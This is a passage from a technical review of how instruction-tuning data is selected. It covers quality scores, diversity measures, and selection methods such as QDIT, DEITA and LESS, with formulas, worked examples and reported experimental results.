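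They sorted the examples by each score, split them into low, middle and high bins with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each bin. With two base models of 8 and 9 billion parameters and two large instruction collections, Natural Instructions and FLAN, this came to 48 training runs. They measured each model's perplexity on answers it had not seen, where lower is better, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the model's own answers.

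Response ratio was the predictor that held up best across models and datasets. Models trained on its high bin had clearly lower perplexity than those trained on its other bins. The ratings were much less decisive because the bins' ranges overlapped heavily, but the high bin was near the top in all four combinations of model and dataset.

Alignment also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle-alignment bin beat the high one. The reason seems to be where the examples with high response ratios fell. On Natural Instructions, 48.7% of them were in the high-alignment bin, while on FLAN 49.2% were in the middle one. When the team removed these examples from FLAN and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the high-alignment examples instead barely changed the results for response ratio.

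The bins have equal token budgets, but these count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens, and the model learns mainly from the answer. In FLAN's high-ratio bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5. In the other two bins, the medians were 113.5 and 3. By these medians, answers made up roughly 36% of the tokens in the high bin and under 3% in the others. The ratio may therefore measure how much training signal a given budget provides, and it doesn't establish that each answer token is better. A long wrong answer to a short question would also score well.

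Necula and colleagues trained briefly on a tenth of each training set, with one random seed. They didn't test model ratings or IFD, so their result doesn't show that response ratio is better than either. They also advise against using any single score as a universal filter, since response ratio would undervalue correct short answers.

### Whether hard examples help with others

IFD measures how hard an example is for the model, but a hard example may teach nothing that is useful elsewhere. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measured usefulness more directly. They placed a candidate example in the prompt as a worked example and checked whether related questions became easier. The candidate's in-context influence on a related example is the drop in that example's IFD:

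$$\mathrm{ICI}_{i\to b} = \mathrm{IFD}(y_b\mid x_b) - \mathrm{IFD}(y_b\mid a_i,\, x_b)$$

Here a_i is the candidate, question and answer together, and b is the related example. If the lighthouse story's score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when the model reads a story about a shipwreck first, the shipwreck story has an influence of 0.1. The candidate's overall score combines its influence on several related examples, with more weight on the examples that resemble it less.

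Han and Huang ranked the examples in two datasets by difficulty and by influence. Harder examples tended to help slightly more, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.26 between the rankings, but choosing the very hardest was a poor way to find the most helpful. Only 10.1% of one dataset's hardest tenth, and 14.4% of the other's, were also in the most influential tenth, when chance alone would give 10%. The paper's abstract states that difficult examples have less influence, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

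This made little difference to the trained models. Han and Huang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of each dataset and used a model judge to compare the result with the same model trained on the full dataset. On their scale, where 1 means the two models performed equally well, selection by influence scored 1.215 on one dataset and selection by difficulty scored 1.198. On the other dataset, influence scored 1.169 and difficulty scored 1.186.

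Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, use worked examples for nearly the opposite purpose. For each candidate, they show the model the most similar example in the dataset. They keep the candidates on which the model's loss then rises the most, on the theory that these reveal a weakness in the model. A rise could also mean that the worked example was irrelevant, or that the candidate's answer is wrong and the worked example made the right answer more likely. Even so, in the team's comparisons, a Llama 2 7B model trained on 520 Alpaca examples chosen this way beat one trained on the whole set.

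### When length and format pass for quality

Length affects nearly all of these scores, but penalising it is risky because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two earlier methods for stopping reward models from favouring length. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but the models then matched human preferences less often overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

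Format can mislead in the same way. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote the same answers in several formats, such as a plain answer or a JSON field. Before fine-tuning, changing only the format moved one model's accuracy on a set of science questions by up to 70 points.

They then trained models on data in four formats and tested them on those four and two others, a full sentence and an answer in brackets. One version used only examples known to be correct, to give training its best chance. For a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy over 12 tasks rose by 25.2 points on the formats seen in training but only 7.4 points on the held-out ones. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the gains were 32.5 and 15.9 points. Testing only on the training formats would have greatly overstated what the smaller model learned. These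 were mostly short classification and multiple-choice tasks, so the gap could differ for long answers.

Gan and colleagues also tested effective rank, a quality score computed from how an example would change the model's weights. In a small test of eight groups of examples, it perfectly separated a cleaned version of the Alpaca data from the original, but it did so by tracking response length. It could not reliably detect wrong answers in their other tests.

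Answer length can distort the final evaluation too. With a limit of 192 tokens per answer, fine-tuning seemed to raise the 9-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K's math word problems from 1.0% to 14.0%. With a limit of 768 tokens, the original model scored 24.0% and the fine-tuned one 14.5%. The original model wrote out its reasoning and ran out of space under the lower limit, while the fine-tuned model gave short answers. A developer who used the lower limit to compare datasets would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning improved the model's performance on these problems.

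### Facts the model does not know

An accurate, well-written answer can still be a bad training example if it depends on facts that the base model lacks. One worry is that the model will learn to state things it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how new facts affected what a model already knew. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact.

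Researchers asked Google's PaLM 2 each factual question in a set many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. If the model never answered correctly, they labelled the fact unknown. They grouped the known facts into levels by how reliably the model recalled them. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on new questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its test accuracy fell as it learned them. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

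$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown examples. Suppose half the set is known and half unknown. If training stops when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. If training continues until the model has learned everything, accuracy falls to 36.4%. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, and so does removing the unknown examples.

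A model trained on facts that PaLM 2 recalled only some of the time scored 43.6%, while one trained only on facts that PaLM 2 always recalled scored 40.5%. Training on the less certain facts seems to have helped the model use similar knowledge in the test.

Later studies examined why new facts do harm. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies to control exactly what the model knew. When every training example of one type of fact, such as where people studied, was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Keeping some known examples of that type in the data or adding a few known facts late in training reduced the damage. A dataset with a low overall share of new facts can therefore still do serious damage if all its facts of one type are new.

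*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found that the model forgot facts it already knew as it learned new ones. Its accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set fell by about 15 points. New facts about fictional places with city-like names disrupted what the model knew about real cities. When the names were random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. If it had only picked up a habit of guessing, the kind of name should not have mattered.

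Kaplan and colleagues cut the drop in accuracy on known facts to about 2 points by also training the model to stay close to the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. Training on 15,000 ordinary Alpaca examples also lowered this accuracy, by 7.4 points from its peak with standard training and 1.7 points with their method.

Guessing may still explain errors about facts the model never learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split training answers into separate claims, tested the base model on each one, and rewrote the answers without the claims it couldn't recall consistently. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after training on the original answers. But this improvement came mainly from making fewer claims. The model refused 252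 of the requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

### What "high quality" can mean

PaLM 2 never correctly answered the question "Where is Benedict located?", to which the answer is Hubbard County. A rater with the right information should give this example the top score for accuracy. PaLM 2 would probably assign the answer a low probability, so its perplexity would be high. Its IFD could also be high, because the question indicates that the answer is a place but not which one. A developer who selects for difficulty might keep the example, while one who selects for fit with the model's existing knowledge would drop it. The example would be harmless for a model that can already answer the question correctly.

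For many measures, a claim that data is high-quality should therefore name the model as well as the measure. Readers can check claims such as "accurate according to ChatGPT", "hard for LLaMA 7B" and "within what Qwen 3 4B can recall", which can pick out very different examples. None of these scores measures whether a model should give the answer, so an accurate and detailed answer about how to poison a neighbour's dog could do well on every score described here.

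## Measuring diversity and what it contributes

Quality scores apply to one example at a time, so developers need separate measures for the diversity of a whole dataset. Researchers have proposed more than 20 diversity measures, which often rank the same datasets differently.

### What can vary

Instructions can vary in topic, task, wording and setting, and responses can also vary in style. Each can change without the others. A thousand requests to summarise news articles may cover a thousand topics but only one task. Even if each request is worded differently, a set in which every request comes from a person in a chat window has no example of an agent working through a company's email.

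*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) divides diversity into variety (the number of categories in a set), balance (how evenly the examples fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). A set split equally between algebra, geometry and calculus has the same variety and balance as one split equally between algebra, cooking and poetry, but much less disparity.

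### The main measures

Most measures use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which places it as a point in space, and texts with similar meanings should end up close together. The simplest measure is the average distance between pairs of examples:

$$\mathrm{AvgDist}(X)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

X is a set of n examples, and d is the distance between two embeddings.

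Coverage compares the chosen set with the pool it came from. For each example in the pool P, it takes the distance to the nearest chosen example:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(X)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\;\min_{x\in X}\, d(p,x)$$

A small gap means that every item in the pool is close to at least one item in the set. This measure is a version of the facility location problem, which planners face when placing warehouses near customers.

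Another approach is to have a language model label each instruction with tags such as "translation" or "travel" and then count the distinct ones:

$$\mathrm{Tags}(X)=\Big|\bigcup_{i} T(x_i)\Big|$$

*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists tagging among the main approaches to measuring diversity, alongside distances and clusters. In tagging, a model assigns each example x_i a set of tags, T(x_i), and the results depend on how fine-grained those tags are.

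Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, proposed a measure called NovelSum, which adds two weights to the sum of distances:

$$\mathrm{NovelSum}(X)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\Big)^{\alpha}\,\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j)$$

The first weight depends on π_i(j), the rank of x_j among the neighbours of x_i. With α set to 1, the distance to the nearest neighbour counts in full, the second-nearest counts half, and the tenth-nearest counts a tenth. The second weight uses σ(x_j), which is 1 divided by the sum of the distances from x_j to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool, so σ(x_j) is large in crowded regions. The team added this weight because mathematics and code problems tend to have similar embeddings even when they differ in ways that a model needs to learn. They set β to 0.5.

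### Five prompts on a line

Suppose a pool has five prompts, and an embedding model places them along a line. A request for a poem is at 0, a birthday toast at 1, a news summary at 2, an explanation of vaccines at 3 and a quadratic equation at 4. Each prompt has its own tag. One training set contains every prompt once. Another of the same size contains three copies of the poem request and two of the equation.

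| Measure | One of each | Three poems, two equations |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Average gap to the pool (lower is better) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Distinct tags | 5 | 2 |
| NovelSum without the density weight | 16.5 | 15.7 |

By average distance, the set full of copies is more diverse. Six of its ten pairs are 4 apart, the greatest distance possible here, and they outweigh the other four, which are at distance 0. The other measures rank the set with one of each as more diverse. NovelSum does so because it gives the most weight to the nearest neighbour, and a copy's nearest neighbour is at distance 0.

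Su and colleagues found that average distance, one of the most popular measures, is also unreliable on real text. They built sequences of five datasets in which only one property (variety, balance or disparity) increased, and checked whether each of 21 measures put the five in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, the rank correlation for average distance was about half what it was on simulated points. Average distance to the nearest neighbour had a much higher correlation, 0.82, and graph entropy had the highest, 0.88.

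No measure responded to just one of the three properties, so a higher score doesn't show which of them increased. The measures also depend on the embedding model. They could not detect differences in topic when the team used a model designed to capture writing style.

### Testing the measures on trained models

A diversity measure can describe a dataset accurately and still be of little use for training. Comparing a few sources, as the LIMA team did, does not isolate the effect of diversity because the sources differ in too many other ways. Yang and colleagues therefore built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, most from one pool of about 396,000 conversations, using several selection methods that did not filter for quality. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset, combined its scores on AlpacaEval and another chat benchmark, and correlated the combined scores with NovelSum and 11 existing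 measures. They repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 datasets.

| Measure | Correlation, Llama 3 8B | Correlation, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words (type-token ratio) | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Coverage of the pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Evenness across clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Spread within clusters | 0.83 | 0.76 |
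| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The type-token ratio did badly because the team computed it within each example and then averaged the results. A dataset made of one example repeated 10,000 times could therefore score as high as a varied one.

NovelSum's correlation is impressive, but some of the comparisons were easy. Datasets with only 100 unique examples averaged −1.35 on the team's standardised performance scale. Those from single collections ranged from −0.14 to 0.83, and those from the full pool, including random samples, from 1.05 to 1.32. A measure could get a high correlation just by separating these groups. Within the full-pool group, NovelSum still ranked the five selection methods correctly except for one swapped neighbouring pair, but the differences were small.

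The correlation also depends on the weights. For Qwen, raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowered it from 0.90 to 0.37. Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum after studying where other measures failed on the Llama datasets, so the Qwen result is the fairer test. Su and colleagues object more generally that a measure may predict performance because it captures something other than diversity.

### Topics, tags and tokens

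In *From Macro to Micro* (AAAI 2026), Li, Li and colleagues varied diversity at three levels. They collected 117,000 instructions and had a single model write all the responses to keep quality similar. They then built series of fixed-size datasets, ranging from the least to the most diverse that each method could produce, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset.

They varied the number of topic clusters at the coarsest level, the number of distinct tags at the middle level, and the number of different tokens at the finest level. They counted only tokens of middling frequency, which excluded common words such as "the" and rare names. They did this once for instructions and once for responses.

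A judge model scored each trained model against one trained on 10,000 random examples, and a score of 50 meant equal performance. The table shows how much the fitted score changed from the least to the most diverse dataset.

| What varied | Instructions, 10,000 examples | Instructions, 30,000 examples | Responses, 10,000 examples | Responses, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
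| Tags | +4.9 | +2.1 | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens | −5.5 | −1.8 | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Token diversity in the responses helped most, especially in the larger datasets, while token diversity in the instructions was harmful. Tag diversity helped more than topic diversity in every comparison. The team explains the token results by noting that supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on response tokens, so variety there affects training directly. However, each level has its own scale from least to most diverse, so the rows do not compare equal amounts of diversity.

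Response length could also explain the trend, since longer responses contain more tokens and length correlated with the score at 0.73. The team repeated the experiment with responses of about 500 tokens and still found the trend. An extended version of *From Macro to Micro* (2025) also reports gains on MMLU, which needs no judge model.

When the team counted whole words instead of tokens, diversity no longer had a clear benefit. They suggest that the units must match the trained model's own tokens, but in the extended version, selecting with another model's tokens still helped. Until someone resolves this, the tag results are easier to interpret.

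### Different stories, same solution

Two mathematics problems can have different words and topics but require exactly the same steps. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, therefore compared examples by what a model would learn from them. For each example, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on it would push a small model's weights. They then applied an existing measure, the Vendi score:

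$$\mathrm{Vendi}(X)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between examples, divided by the number of examples. The score is an effective count of distinct examples, so ten identical examples score 1, and ten with no similarity to each other score 10.

This gradient version, G-Vendi, predicted performance on unfamiliar benchmarks well across more than 300 training runs on mathematics and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For mathematics, its rank correlation with performance was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the Vendi score on ordinary embeddings. Models trained on 10,000 diverse examples often beat models trained on 100,000 less diverse ones on these benchmarks. On test questions similar to the training data, the size of the training set mattered more and its diversity less.

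The team also generated two sets of mathematics problems to separate variety of reasoning from variety of topic. The first used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people that steer the generating model. The second used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, which gave it more varied stories but fewer ways of reasoning. Training on 10,000 examples from the first set gave an average score of 54.8 on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for the second. The embedding-based Vendi score was higher for the second set, so a developer relying on it would have chosen the worse data.

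### Why varied instructions can teach a rule

If every prompt contains the same instruction, a model can reach the same loss whether or not it uses the instruction. Varying the instruction removes this shortcut because the model then needs the instruction to predict the response.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, showed this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Their training prompts always called the four moves up, down, left and right. The test prompts renamed the moves, using, for example, 1 for up and 2 for down. Success with the new names rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero as training continued.

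The models could still find good moves, but they answered with the original names instead of the new ones. The researchers showed this with an altered version of the test, whose prompts asked for numbers but whose scoring accepted only the original words. The models' success rate on it was close to their rate on the ordinary puzzle. The researchers then trained models on prompts that named the four moves with random words, different in each example. These models did far better with unfamiliar names and failed the altered test, as models that use the names in the prompt should.

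The benefit was limited to the features that varied in the training data. Models trained only on answers still did much worse on larger grids and puzzles with more boxes, but training on written-out reasoning helped with both.

### The string-rewriting experiments

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) uses an artificial task to find out how many different instructions a model needs. Each prompt contains a string of letters and a rule for replacing one sequence with another, and the model must apply the rule to the first match. Given "mississippi" and the rule that "iss" becomes "art", the correct output is "martissippi".

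The researchers trained small models from scratch on one million examples and changed only the number of distinct rules, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. They then tested the models on rules that had not appeared in training.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules consistently failed, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule, while those trained on more than 1,000 rules succeeded with only a few examples of each. The researchers' earlier paper, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), reports the sharpest change at about 400 rules. A plausible explanation is that a model can memorise what to do for a few hundred rules, but as the number grows, it becomes easier to learn a general procedure for finding and replacing letters.

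To generalise, models needed several kinds of training rules as well as a large number of them. In another experiment, the sequences in the training rules followed a pattern, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated groups ("abcabc") or mirrored groups. Models trained on one pattern could apply new rules of that kind but scored zero on rules with looser patterns or none. Combining repeated letters with repeated groups didn't help. Models trained on all three patterns generalised, provided there were more than 500 rules.

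With 1,000 rules, a very uneven distribution of rules hurt performance because many hardly appeared. With 10,000 or more, enough rules remained well represented that the unevenness made little difference.

### From strings to assistants

Toy tasks let researchers change the number of instructions and nothing else, which is almost impossible with real data. Experiments with these tasks show that training on more varied instructions can make a model generalise, and that a model can do well on familiar instructions without having learned to follow new ones.

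The threshold does not apply directly to assistants, because the small models started with no knowledge, while a pretrained model has already seen many instructions and may need far fewer new ones. Zhang and colleagues did find similar benefits in pretrained models. Training on more distinct instructions made Llama 2 7B more reliable at replacing a word and encrypting the replacement, and made Mistral 7B more reliable with rules of algebra. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that generalisation depends on the model's ability and the length of training as well as the data. In its experiments with long reasoning answers, performance on other tasks first fell and later rose above its starting level, so a test early in training could have been misleading.

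The result was weaker with real instruction data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 20,000 examples of mathematics, code and logic, and its average benchmark score was 39.1. Replacing half of the examples with general instructions raised the average to 44.9, while using 80,000 examples of the original kind raised it only to 41.7. Most of the gain from general instructions came from a test of following precise instructions. Without that test, the average rose only from 47.3 to 49.0. The two sources of data also differ in more than diversity, so this experiment is less controlled than the string task.

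A larger difference is that every string prompt states its rule and has exactly one correct output. An assistant often has to infer which rule applies, for example by judging whether someone asking about medicines is curious or preparing to cause harm. The string experiments give a reason to vary the situations in safety training, but they do not test whether a model will behave well when doing so conflicts with another goal.

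### Varied prompts and consistent answers

More variety in the responses is not always better. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) trained models on the same instructions with different versions of the answers. Some were the original human answers, and others were GPT-3.5 rewrites that kept the content but made the form more uniform. GPT-3.5 also wrote its own answers, which were more uniform in content too.

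The three versions of the answers to 407 of LIMA's instructions had similar ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Llama 3 8B's win rate against a GPT-4 model was 1.9% after training on the human answers, 3.6% with the rewritten ones and 5.7% with GPT-3.5's own. The judge was another language model and may have favored chatbot-style writing. But the order was the same on coding tests, which run the programs and need no judge. The average share of problems solved on the first attempt was 26.6% with the human answers, 29.8% with the rewritten ones and 31.0% with GPT-3.5's own.

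Consistency did not make up for poor answers. Llama 2 13B's own coding answers were also consistent but often wrong, and training on them gave a score of 26.4%, slightly lower than training on the human answers.

These results are compatible with the finding that token diversity in responses helps. One model wrote all the responses in that study, so their content could vary while their style stayed fairly uniform.

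Inconsistent decisions are a more serious problem than inconsistent style. Suppose a share p of the training answers to a request are refusals, and the model refuses with probability q. The part of the loss that depends on this choice is:

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

It is lowest when q equals p. If half the training answers give a stranger's home address and half are refusals, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the cases, the model learns to give the address about half the time. Different answers are useful when the prompt contains the reason for the difference, such as a request for a shop's address instead of a private person's.

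## Selection rules and whether they beat random sampling

A developer who can train on only 10,000 examples from a pool of a million needs a rule for choosing them. Random sampling is the simplest rule, and it roughly preserves the pool's variety. Scoring the whole pool takes work and computing time, so it is worthwhile only if the chosen examples produce a better model than a random sample would. On large pools, many published selection methods do no better than random sampling.

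### Why the best-scored examples are often alike

Quality scores reward particular traits, so top-ranked examples tend to share them, as the story requests at the top of the difficulty ranking did. Under a fixed budget, each near-copy takes a place that an example of another task could have filled.

In *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024) chose sets of 3,000 Alpaca examples in different ways and compared their variety by counting the distinct pairs of main verb and object in the instructions, such as "write" with "story". A random sample contained 1,308 pairs, almost as many as the 1,347 in a set chosen for variety. Choosing by quality alone gave a less varied set than random sampling.

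### Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning (QDIT), first needs a measure of how well a chosen set A covers the whole pool V:

$$d(A)=\sum_{v\in V}\;\max_{a\in A}\,\mathrm{sim}(a,v)$$

This is the facility location measure again, except that it adds up each pool example's similarity to its nearest chosen example, so higher is better. The function sim compares the embeddings of two instructions and is 1 for identical instructions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

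A new example adds to coverage only if it represents something that the set doesn't already represent well. In the first version of the paper, Bukharin and Zhao (2023) define this gain as the change in coverage, and QDIT combines it with a quality score q(a):

$$d(a\mid A)=d(A\cup\{a\})-d(A), \qquad f(a\mid A)=(1-\alpha)\,d(a\mid A)+\alpha\,q(a)$$

The weight α ranges from 0, where the method ignores quality, to 1, where it takes the top-scored examples, as AlpaGasus did. ChatGPT rated the quality of the Alpaca examples, and a reward model scored those in the other datasets.

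Checking every possible set of 10,000 examples would take far too long, so QDIT is greedy:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Compute f for every example still in the pool.
3. Add the example with the highest value.
4. Recompute the coverage gains, which shrink for anything similar to the new choice.
5. Repeat until the budget is full.

Assuming P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a better worst-case result for coverage alone. With some standard shortcuts, choosing 10,000 examples took about nine minutes on one GPU, while training on them took 48 minutes on eight. The nine minutes exclude the time to compute the embeddings and quality scores.

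### Choosing three examples from five

Suppose a pool contains two quadratic equations, a linear equation, a letter of condolence and a soup recipe, and the budget is three. The quadratics have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.8 to the linear equation. The letter and the recipe have a similarity of 0.2, and neither resembles the algebra at all. Dividing coverage by five, the size of the pool, puts it on the same scale as quality. With α at 0.5, the three rounds go as follows:

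| Example | Quality | Gain, round 1 | Score, round 1 | Gain, round 2 | Score, round 2 | Gain, round 3 | Score, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic A | 1.00 | 0.54 | **0.770** | – | – | – | – |
| Quadratic B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.720 | 0.02 | 0.460 | 0.02 | **0.460** |
| Linear equation | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.685 | 0.04 | 0.445 | 0.04 | 0.445 |
| Letter | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.520 | 0.24 | **0.520** | – | – |
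| Recipe | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.420 | 0.24 | 0.420 | 0.16 | 0.380 |

In round 1, quadratic A covers itself (1), the other quadratic (0.9) and the linear equation (0.8), for a total of 2.7, or 0.54 after dividing by five. Once A is in the set, quadratic B adds almost nothing, because A already covers it at 0.9, so the letter is picked in round 2 despite its lower quality. In round 3, the recipe would still add the most coverage, but not enough to make up for its low quality, so B takes the last slot.

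Selecting by quality alone would have given the three algebra problems, with an average quality of 0.92 and coverage of 0.60, compared with 0.90 and 0.80 for QDIT's set. With α above about 0.69, quadratic B would be selected in round 2 instead of the letter. The outcome also depends on the scales of the two terms. Without the division, the coverage gains would grow with the size of the pool, so the same α would balance quality and coverage differently in each pool.

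### What coverage changed in trained models

Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on sets chosen from five datasets, with 10,000 examples from each large dataset and fewer from the small ones. They graded the models' answers with the reward model and had Claude 2 compare them with answers from a model trained on all of Alpaca. They computed a winning score from these comparisons, which is 1 when wins and losses are equal.

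QDIT raised the average winning score by 4.17% over quality-only selection. The reward score on each model's worst tenth of answers rose by 5.2%, and the winning score on the hardest tenth of prompts rose by 6.26%. The reward score on the best tenth of answers barely changed. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that diversity mainly improves worst-case and average performance.

The two measures give different results here. Averaged over the same five datasets, the winning score for the top tenth of prompts rose by about 8%, more than for the hardest tenth. On one dataset, a mixture of three collections, QDIT did slightly worse than quality-only selection on the hardest tenth. The claim about worst cases therefore depends mainly on the reward score, where the gain was small in absolute terms. Quality-only selection raised the reward for the worst tenth of answers by about 0.62 points over random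 sampling, and coverage added another 0.14. For four of the five datasets, the same reward model selected the training examples and graded the answers, which probably inflates both methods' gains over random sampling.

Random sampling compares better on standard benchmarks, which don't depend on the reward model. In average score across six of them, random sampling beat quality-only selection on three of the five datasets, and QDIT beat random sampling on four. Values of α from 0.5 to 0.9 usually worked best, and both 0.1 and 1 did clearly worse.

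One test prompt, a request for short video ideas, suggests why coverage might help. The closest instruction in the quality-only training set had nothing to do with videos, and the model trained on that set just repeated the requirements. QDIT's set contained a request for a short video about nutrition, and its model produced useful suggestions.

### DEITA ranks first and then skips near-copies

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, used a simpler rule for their DEITA models. It multiplies a complexity score for the instruction by a quality score for the response, sorts the pool by the result, and goes down the list. It skips any example too similar to one already chosen and stops when the budget is full. (The paper's formula keeps examples whose distance is *below* a threshold, which taken literally would keep the near-copies, but the stated purpose is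 to remove redundancy.)

On the pool of five, with a similarity cutoff of 0.85, this kind of rule would select quadratic A, skip quadratic B and then select the linear equation, whose similarity to quadratic A is only 0.8. With a budget of two, it would leave out the letter. Skipping near-copies prevents repetition but doesn't make the set represent the rest of the pool. Bukharin and colleagues tested a similar rule on one large dataset. That rule's average performance was slightly below QDIT's, and its worst-case performance was often much lower.

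DEITA bases its scores on comparisons because ChatGPT gives most examples nearly the same number when it rates them directly. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 2,000 seed examples step by step, making the instructions more complex or the responses better. ChatGPT then ranked six versions of each example side by side, which brought out small differences. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the resulting scores, so they could rate the whole pool cheaply.

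DEITA, a method for selecting training data, beat random sampling when each was used to choose 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 for fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model trained on DEITA's selection scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, while the model trained on a random selection scored 5.84. A model trained on 3,000 examples selected by DEITA matched one trained on the entire pool.

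Other rules did much worse in the same experiments. Choosing the responses with the highest perplexity gave 4.06, well below random sampling, because those responses were typically very short. In a second, lower-quality pool, selecting by difficulty score gave 2.46, compared with 4.93 for random sampling. Taking the longest responses from that pool gave 5.65, almost the same as the 5.67 from the trained quality scorer. Model judges often favour longer responses, so it is hard to tell how much of the scorer's success came from anything other than length.

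### Choosing data for a known target

QDIT and DEITA select data for general use. If a developer has a few examples of the task that matters, selection can aim at it directly. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, did this by estimating how training on one example changes the loss on another. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent on a training example z, the change in the loss on a target example z′ is approximately:

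$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta_t\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t),\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\big\rangle$$

θ_t is the model's weights at step t, η_t is the size of the step, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on z lowers the loss on z′. If they point in opposite directions, training on z raises it.

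Two changes make this usable for language models. Developers usually train with an algorithm called Adam, which rescales each step using earlier gradients, so Xia and colleagues replaced the gradient of z with the step that Adam would take, written Γ. They also found that long responses have smaller average gradients, which would have biased the selection towards short examples. Comparing only directions, with the cosine of the angle between them, reduces this bias:

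$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z';\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

The sum runs over N saved versions of the model, each weighted by the average step size at that stage. LESS gets these versions by briefly training the model on a random 5% of the pool. It then computes each candidate's gradient at every version, compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers, and keeps the candidates that score highest on any part of the target task.

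One target example was a question in Bengali with a passage containing the answer. Matching by words or by the model's hidden states selected other Bengali examples, on tasks such as detecting hate speech. The example LESS ranked highest was in English but also required finding an answer in a passage.

LESS selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 training examples for each of three benchmarks. Llama 2 7B scored 50.2 on MMLU when trained on the selected examples, compared with 46.5 for a random 5% and 51.6 for the full pool. On TyDi QA, which has questions in nine languages, the corresponding scores were 56.2, 52.7 and 54.0. LESS reports a gain over random sampling of 2 to 5 points, but the gain for Llama 2 13B on MMLU was only 0.6.

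LESS also does not filter out repetition, so two identical examples would both rank highly. The method takes a lot of compute, and calculating the gradients for this modest pool took 48 hours on one GPU.

### Hidden states and taking turns

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a cheaper method called RDS+. A model reads each example once, without training, and the method averages the model's internal states at the last layer:

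$$e=\sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\cdots+L}$$

Here h_i is the state at token i, and L is the number of tokens. Later tokens get more weight because a language model processes text from left to right, so only the later states reflect most of the text. A candidate counts as similar to a target example if their averages point in nearly the same direction.

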